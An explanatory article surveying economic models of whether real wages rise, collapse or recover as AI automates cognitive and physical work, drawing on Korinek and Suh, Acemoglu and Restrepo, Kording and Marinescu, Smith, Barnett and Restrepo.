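# Will wages rise, collapse or recover as AI automates cognitive work?

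## What decides whether automation raises or lowers wages?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of the past two hundred years, it mainly affected physical and routine work, such as weaving, harvesting and bookkeeping. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to cognitive work, such as programming, legal research and reading medical scans. Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, and economists have begun to model how wages would change as AI approaches AGI. "Wage" here means the real wage, or pay measured by what it can buy.

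Economic models predict very different outcomes for wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes some futures in which wages rise forever and others in which they collapse. Yet most of the economists who disagree about the outcome start from the same older theory of how wages are set and how machines take over work task by task.

### The wage and the last worker hired

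In a competitive labor market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose an eleventh baker would add $200 a day to a bakery's sales, after the cost of ingredients. If the wage is below $200, the bakery and its rivals gain by hiring and bid the wage up, but above $200 nobody hires the eleventh baker. Economists call the $200 the marginal product of labor. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same rule to a world with AGI, where pay depends on the cost of the computing power that could replace a person.

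Wages depend on what one more worker adds to output, not on average output per worker, so an economy can produce far more while its wages fall. How much that worker adds depends on how scarce labor is relative to other inputs. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains economic history in these terms. Before industrialization, the scarce input was land. Population grew until one more worker on the same fields added only enough to keep that worker alive, which kept wages at subsistence. Industrial economies rely instead on capital, meaning the machines, buildings and computers that people accumulate through saving. Capital could grow much faster than the workforce, which made labor the scarce input, and pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. Korinek writes the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where Y is output, A technology,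 K capital and L labor. With AGI and capable robots, it becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines that add directly to the supply of labor. Firms can build as many of these machines as they find worthwhile.

Real labor markets are less competitive than the bakery example. An employer who cuts pay slightly loses some workers but seldom all of them, because changing jobs is hard and there may be few other employers. Economists call this monopsony power, and it lets firms pay workers less than the value they add. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame it for most of what has gone wrong with American pay. They write that since 1979, only the best-paid tenth of workers have seen their pay grow at close to the pace of productivity. They attribute this to weaker unions, a minimum wage that lost value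 and a tolerance for high unemployment. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity accelerated, but most workers still got healthy raises because unemployment was low. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), where both work, repeated the argument in May.

This is a good reason not to blame technology for every disappointing decade, but it is less relevant to AGI. Stronger unions can close a gap between pay and marginal product, but few firms will keep hiring at a wage above what a worker adds. The fear is that AGI will reduce what a worker adds. Bivens and Zipperer allow that AI could be the exception, though they saw no evidence of it in 2024.

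### Tasks and the three forces

Most economists now use a task model to study how machines change labor's marginal product. The model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives the standard version. In this model, automation moves a task from people to machines, which puts both upward and downward pressure on wages.

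The displacement effect of automation lowers wages. Workers who used to do the automated task must move to the remaining tasks, and as more people do those tasks, each additional worker adds less to output. The productivity effect raises wages. Firms automate because the machine is cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do. Which effect is larger depends on how much money the machine saves. A self-checkout till that costs nearly as much as a cashier displaces the cashier but lowers costs very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so", and in their model these harm workers more than technologies that save much more.

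A third force, which economists call reinstatement, counteracts displacement when the economy creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, reinstatement always raises the demand for labor. Their breakdown of industry data attributes the slow employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

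### Will new tasks keep coming?

Many labor economists expect new tasks to keep appearing because they have appeared for so long. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured this with the index of about 30,000 occupational titles that US Census staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. They compared successive editions to find when each title was added. For example, "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports their estimate that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties added after 1940, and 74 percent among professionals.

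New work does not follow from automation as such, however. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They separated inventions that replace what workers do from inventions that improve or extend what an occupation produces. The second kind led to new job titles and to more employment. The first kind led to no new titles and reduced employment, and its effect seems to have grown stronger since 1980, while the benefit from the second kind has not. (The researchers warn that their measures are too coarse to be sure of that trend.)

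The rate at which new work appears is also hard to measure. Using the same team's data, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that job titles added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent of labor in 2000, while those added over the longer period from 2000 to 2018 accounted for 9.9 percent in 2018. An older series by Lin, which uses different baselines, puts new work at only 4.4 percent of employment in 2000.

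Korinek and Suh accept the history but dispute its relevance. They divide work much more finely, into elementary or "atomistic" tasks close to the basic functions of the brain. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, planning a lecture, decoding a student's question and reading students' facial expressions. At that level, they argue, innovation only recombines old tasks into new jobs. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. The job is new, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a text, reading the result and judging whether to try again, which are all old tasks. If machines can already do these tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

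*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduces a test of how much remote work AI can automate, makes a similar point about calculators. The electronic calculator replaced people who did calculations for a living but could not do the jobs they retrained for, whereas an AI with general cognitive skills could also do those new jobs.

The historical growth of new job titles in the census cannot settle this dispute. Autor and colleagues note that new work is often fresh expertise within an existing activity, or a niche such as nail care that has grown large, and only rarely a fundamentally new human endeavor. That fits Korinek and Suh's picture of recombination quite well. But from 1940 to 2018 machines could do only a small part of the elementary functions, so new jobs would have gone to people under either theory. The dispute is over whether some elementary functions will stay out of reach of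 machines, or cost more to automate than to leave to people.

### Complements, substitutes and the Baumol effect

If AI remains unable to do some tasks, the wages for those tasks will depend on how easily other tasks can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. When it is below 1, they are complements. For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooking but no waiters gains little from more cooking. Serving is then a bottleneck, meaning an input that limits output however much there is of everything else.

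In their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model of automation in which tasks are complements. They started from William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people don't buy enough extra to make up for it. Spending shifts to whatever remains slow and costly to produce. This is the Baumol effect, and it raises people's pay when they do that work.

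In the model, β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and ρ is a number below zero that makes the tasks complements (the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ)). The income of capital divided by the income of labor comes to

(β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

Automation raises the first term, which shifts income toward capital. Accumulating machines lowers the second because ρ is negative, which means the price of what machines make falls faster than its quantity grows. If ρ = −1 (an elasticity of one half) and automation spreads from half of all tasks to two thirds, the first term rises from 1 to 4, so capital per worker must quadruple to keep the division of income unchanged.

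In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks done by people falls toward zero, yet labor ends up with about two thirds of national income. This result requires that automation approach 100 percent without ever reaching it. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough to predict which of the two terms will dominate.

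There is some evidence that the share of output paid to machines falls as they become abundant. Charles Jones pointed out in a seminar (San Francisco Fed, *Chad Jones*, 2025) that payments to computers fell from about 3 percent of US output to 2 percent over 25 years in which computers spread everywhere. Bottlenecks also hold back the gains from automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". In an illustrative calculation by Jones, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replacing all cognitive labor raises output by only 19 percent.

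### An example with 100 tasks

A simple numerical example shows how automation can raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In the example, one product represents everything the economy makes. Each unit requires 100 different tasks in fixed proportions, so no task can replace another. Each task takes a person one hour, any worker can do any task, and machine time is so plentiful that it is almost free.

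With no automation, one unit takes 100 hours of human work, and competition sets the hourly wage at one hundredth of a unit. If machines take over 50 of the 100 tasks, the workers move to the other 50. Each unit then takes 50 human hours, and because the machines cost almost nothing, workers still receive nearly all of the unit's value. Output per worker and the wage both double. With 90 tasks automated, both are ten times their level without automation.

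| Tasks automated | Human hours per unit | Hourly wage, in units | Wage relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Once machines can do all 100 tasks, workers compete with them at every task, and an hour of human work is worth only the cost of the machine time it saves. That is very little money, but the product is also very cheap by then. If every task costs the machines the same, automating the last one cuts the wage, measured in what it buys, by 99 percent from its peak. An hour's pay then buys one hundredth of a unit, the same as before any task was automated.

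Wages rise at each of the first 99 steps, and each gain is larger than the one before. We should therefore expect wages to rise during automation whether people will always be needed for some work or will soon not be needed at all.

Some of these gains also depend on assuming that workers can switch tasks and that machines are plentiful. If the people who lose the first 50 tasks cannot learn the other 50, output does not rise. The workers still in demand divide the output among themselves, and the rest earn almost nothing. If machines are scarce, some workers must keep competing with them on automated tasks, and wages can drop well before the hundredth task is automated. Korinek and Suh's model centers on this possibility.

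### The level of wages and labor's share

The average wage can rise even as the labor share, the part of national income or output that goes to workers, falls, because the average wage equals the labor share times output per hour of work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official figures showing that the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. A rise of just over 16 percent in output per hour would have offset that fall. Output per hour grew by much more, so the average wage rose.

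Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in labor's share of income helped raise US wages. They show that, for a given amount of capital per worker, there is a labor share that maximizes the wage. When labor's share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises the wage, because output grows by more than the share shrinks. More automation lowers the wage once the share is below that level. They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries were all above it, and that the declining share accounted for about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose slowly after 1995, which they estimate slightly slowed wage growth.

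These estimates cover modest changes around the labor shares of recent decades. They don't establish what would happen to wages if the labor share fell toward zero, and in the theory wages start to fall at some point before it gets there. The estimates also assume competitive markets. If the labor share falls because firms have gained power over pay or prices, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, since no gain in output makes up for the loss. Bivens and Zipperer believe that much of the American decline in the labor share happened for this reason, but data on the labor share alone can't confirm whether they are right.

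## Why do some models have wages rise and then fall?

In the example with 100 tasks, machine time was almost free, so wages fell only when machines took over the last task. Real machines are costly to build. Korinek and Suh show that when capital is limited, wages can collapse while there are still many tasks that only people do. Wages also rise and then fall in Kording and Marinescu's (2025) *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, but there the cause is that AI pushes people out of desk work and into physical jobs.

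### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh rank every elementary task by its complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. By this measure, walking on two legs over rough ground is far more complex than adding up a spreadsheet, though people find walking easy. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, called the automation frontier. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has for decades. The share of tasks below it, written Φ, rises too, at a pace that depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

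The economy spreads its capital, K, over the tasks below the frontier and its workers, L, over the tasks above it. (One unit of capital does as much of a task as one worker.) Each automated task therefore gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. As the frontier rises, the same capital has to cover more tasks, while workers crowd into fewer. Labor earns more than capital only as long as human tasks are the ones with less input, which means as long as

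Φ < K/(K + L)

Past this threshold, firms gain by moving some workers back to automated tasks. Those workers compete directly with machines, and the wage equals the return on a unit of capital. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so labor stops being scarce past it even when tasks are strong complements.

Korinek and Suh set K at 4.6, L at 1, the technology level A at 0.5 and the elasticity at 0.5. They put today's Φ at 0.608, which gives workers 66 percent of output. The threshold is then 4.6/5.6, or about 0.82. Below it, the wage is

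w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

The table shows the wage from this formula for their capital stock and for one twice as large.

| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Wage with K = 4.6 | Wage with K = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.400 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 0.608 (today) | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 0.700 | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 0.821 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage peaks when Φ is about 0.58, so today's economy is already slightly past the peak. Further automation with no new capital would cut the wage by almost two thirds, to its level before any automation. Wages can keep rising from here only because people keep building machines. With twice the capital, automation could reach 70 percent of tasks and the wage would be over 50 percent higher than today.

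The fall can also be abrupt. In another of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, capital is ten times labor and the elasticity is only 0.2. Wages climb faster and faster until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Soon afterwards, wages drop by about 85 percent, reaching their lowest point when machines do 91 percent of tasks.

Some economists argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so they will always find gainful work. Korinek agrees that people will always have a comparative advantage, but points out that it guarantees some gain from trade without determining its size. He notes that horses and humans have always had comparative advantages relative to each other, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced the economic value of horses.

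### The race between automation and capital

Automation makes capital more profitable, which encourages people to save and build more of it. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage must lie between two paths. On the lower path, capital never grows, and the wage rises and then falls, as in the table. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly, and the wage rises with every advance in automation until full automation. At that point the two paths meet at a low wage, which no amount of saving can prevent.

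The outcome therefore depends on how many tasks stay above the automation frontier and how quickly that number shrinks. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, automation eventually reaches all of them. If they have no maximum, or if society reserves some jobs for people (Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers), some human tasks will always remain. Korinek and Suh's four simulations cover both possibilities.

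| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Share shrinks by 1 percent a year | Grow roughly with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Share drops quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

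The 5-year and 20-year timelines come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in 2023, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. In the burst scenario, the wage collapse is temporary. Machines take over so many tasks at once that there is too little capital to keep labor scarce, but by about year 9 the economy has built enough capital to make the human tasks scarce again.

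When a long tail of human tasks remains, wages keep growing as long as automation stays below a maximum speed, which depends on how fast capital can grow. In a nearly fully automated economy, a unit of capital yields 0.5 a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2 for their reluctance to postpone consumption, gives long-run growth of 18 percent a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation and the wage falls permanently to 0.5. Faster automation raises wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9 percent a year, when wages grow by 18 percent a year, and lowers wage growth beyond that point.

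In the business-as-usual scenario, the stock of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, far below the limit. On the 20-year path to AGI, people lose the same number of tasks every year, so the percentage of remaining tasks lost each year grows. It starts at 5 percent and passes 18 percent around year 14.

These speed limits depend on the assumption that capital would yield 50 percent a year. If it yielded 30 percent, the same formula would put the limit at 8 percent. Still, slower automation is clearly better for wages, and Korinek and Suh write in their abstract that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

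### Other things that could run short

A long tail of human tasks does not protect wages if the economy also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such a resource, which receives 10 percent of income, to the business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so building more eventually stops being worthwhile. The capital stock then stops growing while automation continues, and automation eventually overtakes it.

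Faster innovation can make wages grow again after a collapse. If AI also automates research, the technology level A rises, and the wage never falls below A. In Korinek and Suh's version, this leads to explosive growth within about ten years. They expect fixed resources to slow that growth eventually, but they do not model automated research and fixed resources together. Innovation plays a much smaller part in a more recent paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. The paper assumes that physical tasks hold research back, and even in its most extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030.

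Compute can also be scarce for a while, and in Korinek and Suh's model this shortage alone can make wages fall and then recover. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, but there are few of the chips it needs. At first people keep doing most of that work, and their wages fall as each new batch of chips competes with them. Once there are enough chips to do all of that work, everyone has moved to other tasks, and further chips raise wages.

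The 2026 paper shows how much capital has to respond for AI to raise the average wage. It assumes that the capital stock increases by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return on capital. In its three scenarios, the average wage in 2030 is then 0.7, 2.1 and 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. By its approximate formula, the average wage would be lower than without AI if the capital response were below about 1.3 percent in the middle scenario, or below about 1 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the average combines pay in cognitive occupations that is 11.5 percent lower than without AI with pay in all other occupations that is about 34 percent higher. The paper stops at 2030 and leaves out robots, so it does not test what happens near full automation.

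Korinek and Suh find a similar split when workers in their model differ in the most complex task they can do. As machines become able to do more complex tasks, an ever smaller group of workers earns ever higher wages, and everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### Why more intelligence yields less and less

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labor economist, observe that AI is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment. They report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, whereas the price of industrial robots took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. They therefore divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers all work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical,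 even when they take a lot of thought.

The two sectors are complements. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, compares them to the brain and arms of a baseball player: a smarter brain helps, but some balls are out of reach however clever the batter is. In the model, P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

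Kording and Marinescu set τ, the weight of the physical sector, at 0.2 and ρ at −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.6. Suppose P and I both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises total output to 4.4, a hundred times as much to 8.7, and a thousand times as much to 10.5. No amount of intelligence can raise it above 11.2 unless physical output grows too. They call this intelligence saturation. It resembles the Baumol effect, with physical work as the slow-growing sector.

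Their evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. They cite studies in which the very highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them, and in which research yields less per researcher every year. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. They also cite a late-2024 US survey in which generative AI saved workers an average of 1.4 percent of their time. But a survey of 2024 chatbots is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026. We can also learn little from differences in people's test scores about machines that firms can copy by the million. The stronger argument is simply that nobody can build a car or cook a meal by thinking alone.

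As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it has two opposing effects on wages. The scale effect raises them because more intelligence output makes each hour of physical work more valuable, as when AI improves a restaurant's marketing and food purchasing. The reallocation effect lowers them because workers who leave desk jobs crowd into physical work, where equipment is limited. These are the same productivity and displacement effects, but between two sectors. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, the scale effect is larger early on and the reallocation effect is larger later, so wages rise and then fall.

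### How solid is the fall?

The fall in this model depends heavily on a few choices. Körding and Marinescu say they chose the physical sector's weight in the economy (0.2) and equipment's weight within that sector (0.7) to illustrate a rise and fall. Neither weight has a simple counterpart in the data. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35, wages rise throughout. They therefore write in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that the rise and fall "isn't a prediction".

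The baseline also holds the amount of AI capital fixed while AI spreads to new tasks. This matters because giving AI more tasks and adding more AI are different things in the model. The former takes work away from people. The latter gives them more to work with. Kording and Marinescu ran three further simulations in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while AI capital keeps growing:

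- When AI capital doubles every 6 months, wages rise quickly and then level off.
- When it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but never fall.
- When it doubles every 24 months and the two sectors are substitutes (an elasticity of 1.33), wages fall before AI has taken over all intelligence tasks and then slowly recover.

Doubling every 6 months multiplies AI capital by about 1,000 over the five years, and doubling every 24 months multiplies it by less than 6. If the sectors are complements, even the slower pace prevents the fall in wages. Wages therefore fall only if AI capital barely grows or virtual services easily replace physical ones. Easy substitution also prevents saturation, so wages can grow without limit after the transition.

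The model's weakest point is its treatment of robots. A reader who replied to Kording's post objected that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would soon automate physical work too. Kording and Marinescu answer that one can redraw the line between the sectors to put whatever machines cannot do cheaply on the human side. This works only as long as there is something machines cannot do cheaply. They accept that wages would fall to zero if capital replaced all labor, but think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. Korinek instead assumes that robots able to do any physical job will arrive soon after AGI. This disagreement explains more of the difference between the two models than their mathematics does.

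### A test using employment data

Kording and Marinescu's model has one implication that we can check without knowing most of the parameters. Under their assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the physical sector's share of employment rises. Automation always increases output in the model, so wages cannot fall unless workers crowd into physical jobs. (The op-ed by Körding and Marinescu states the test backwards, with a rising share of intelligence jobs as the warning sign. The paper and Kording's own post have it the right way round.)

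A rising physical share is not enough by itself, because output may rise faster. In the baseline, where substitution is as hard between the sectors as it is between labor and equipment in physical work, the rule for small changes is

% change in wage = 1.67 × (% change in output − % change in the physical employment share)

For example, suppose automation raises output by 2 percent and the physical share of employment from 30 to 30.9 percent, a 3 percent increase. Wages then fall by about 1.7 percent. If the physical share instead stays at 30 percent, wages rise by about 3.3 percent.

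Applying the test requires deciding which jobs are physical, and different measures give different shares. About 30 percent of American workers need to use their feet or legs at work, and 34 percent do no keyboarding, but manual occupations account for 44 percent of employment. The test also assumes that AI automates only intelligence tasks. If robots were displacing warehouse workers, wages and the physical share could both fall.

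### Slowing automation and building physical capital

Slowing automation could prevent the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which happens because automation outpaces the growth of capital. They simulate a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth on the 20-year path to AGI. For the first 14 years it does nothing, because automation is still slow enough to help workers. After that it holds automation back, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. Korinek argues elsewhere that a small share of the extra output from AGI would be enough to compensate workers for their lost wages, though he expects the politics to be difficult. If he is right about the economics, a permanent slowdown is a very expensive way to support incomes, and a temporary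 one is mainly useful for gaining time.

Kording and Marinescu would use that time to invest in physical capital. When they double the physical capital in their simulation, wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak, because the workers who move into physical jobs have more equipment. They think a tax on AI would be hard to design, because it should discourage firms from replacing workers but not from using more AI in ways that raise wages. A subsidy for physical investment, for instance in construction or hospitality, is easier to target.

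## If AI can do every job, what sets the wage?

People now earn a premium for work that machines cannot do. If AI could do every job, that premium would disappear. People might still find work, because the chips and electricity AI needs would be limited, and its owners would have to choose which jobs to use them for. Predicted wages for that work range from higher than today's to less than the cost of food.

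### The case for well-paid work

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes an optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished in 2026. He assumes that AI is better than people at everything. Suppose some amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less value. The AI should therefore do the engineering and the doctor should see the patients. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less than the AI does by practicing it.

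Smith thinks this remains true however cheap compute becomes. More AI makes society richer, which raises demand for the most valuable uses of AI, so using it for anything else means giving up more. He writes that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. It requires a limit on something that AI needs and people do not, such as compute. People also need energy and land. If AI companies could always turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith doubts that adding compute will be so easy, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years for reasons unrelated to energy. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve, and in 2026 he called for laws to keep data centers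 from using too much energy and land.

Smith's example also implies a ceiling on the doctor's pay. She does a fifth as much per hour as the AI, so an hour of her work saves a fifth of an hour of the AI's compute, and that fifth is worth $400 in engineering. If she charged more than $400 an hour, it would be cheaper to move compute from engineering and have the AI see her patients. Richer patients cannot raise that ceiling unless compute becomes more valuable.

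### The case for wages below subsistence

Comparative advantage also sets no minimum wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

As in Korinek's formulas, A is technology, K is capital and L is labor, and AGI adds to L. W is land, or any other resource that investment cannot increase, and the exponents add up to 1. A huge increase in L lowers the value of each additional worker unless the other terms grow enough to offset it.

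Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplies the supply of labor by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37 percent, because the amount of land hasn't changed. Technology would have to improve by 58 percent to offset that fall.

Barnett thinks technology may well improve that much, since AGI would speed up research, and that wages could rise for many years. But technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGIs lowers wages even if capital grows with them.

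Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages. When wages fell below what people needed to survive, workers died, and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AGIs would remove this floor, because they can keep working as long as their output covers their running costs, which may be lower than a person's cost of living.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His long-run argument gives little support to the 20-year figure, since he believes technology is still far from its limits. Even the 100-year figure requires growth fast enough to bring technology close to those limits within a century.

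### What happened to horses

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests these arguments on horses. New technology made horses more useful for a long time. A horse could pull 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, and railways created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. But the internal combustion engine later replaced many horses, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85 percent below its peak.

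Horses kept their comparative advantage when tractors arrived. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse's comparative advantage is in plowing. Each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that hauling earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that did not solve the problem because horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

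This history supports Barnett's point that a comparative advantage can be worth less than a worker's upkeep. It also shows why Smith's condition matters. Smith notes that horses lost out because they competed with motor vehicles for urban land and human attention.

The analogy also fails because horses could not own assets or vote. All the gains from tractors went to people, who then decided how many horses to keep. People can own shares in AI companies, and in democracies they can vote to tax those companies. So they can live well on low wages if they have another source of income, as Barnett also stresses.

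People may also prefer to buy things made by other people. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that when automation makes some products cheaper, people spend the savings elsewhere, often on services that need a lot of human labor. If AI completely takes over 85 percent of the economy, and at least 30 percent of spending on the rest pays for human work, labor still gets at least 4.5 percent of income. That is about one thirteenth of the US labor share in 2019, so output would have to grow thirteenfold for workers to earn as much in total. The article acknowledges a counterargument by the economist Philip Trammell, who expects an ever wider choice of AI products to draw spending away from human work.

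### A wage tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo generalizes the ceiling on the doctor's pay. In his model, AGI with enough compute can do any work, including physical work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work takes far more compute to replace than other work.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can grow forever only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows forever. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

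Smith's example has AI and people each specializing in what they do relatively best. Restrepo shows that this cannot last for bottleneck work. Suppose only people deliver goods. AI's output grows with the supply of compute, but the number of people does not, so deliveries hold back everything else and become ever more valuable. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to use compute for deliveries too. Only supplementary work can remain exclusively human. Similarly, in trade theory, a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

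If AI and people do the same work, a worker is worth exactly the compute she saves. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than that, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs. When all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. As Q grows, workers' total pay stays at A·H, but their share of output, H/(Q + H), falls toward zero.

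It could take a while for the world's computing power to match that of its people. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and that of all existing computers at about 10^21. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to replace a worker, the supply would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of eight billion people. If AI needed less, it would take fewer doublings.

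Smith expects compute to become ever more valuable. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of compute levels off, and so do wages, because AI can expand every bottleneck at once and no single use becomes ever more profitable. Wages can keep rising if AI also does research, because better technology makes both compute and workers more productive. For example, if compute grows by 20 percent a year and Restrepo's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2, his formulas imply that output grows by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. Smith's hope of steadily rising pay therefore depends on continued innovation as well as abundant compute.

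### Gradual and sudden adjustment

The path to this outcome depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers' pay declines for a while as they leave an automated task, but it never drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. By the time firms automate a worker's last task, her wage already equals the cost of replacing her.

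If compute is plentiful but algorithms are missing, wages change abruptly, because firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Suppose AI can do everything a radiologist does except one step, and the compute for the whole job would cost $30 an hour. Radiologists might earn $300 an hour because only they can do that step. When an algorithm for it appears, their pay drops to $30. Workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn more than ever, so inequality may rise sharply.

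In *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a mixture of the two paths. They also question his assumption that compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, but by 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. They cite research on computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of having AI do a given task has recently fallen faster than that.

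If compute stops growing, some bottleneck work could stay human. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes this argument about physical work, which may take enormous amounts of compute to automate. It lets automation costs vary by task and presents this as a change to Restrepo's model, but his model already allows it. The revised version protects workers by assuming that compute is limited or that some tasks are impossible to automate, and either assumption contradicts one of Restrepo's premises.

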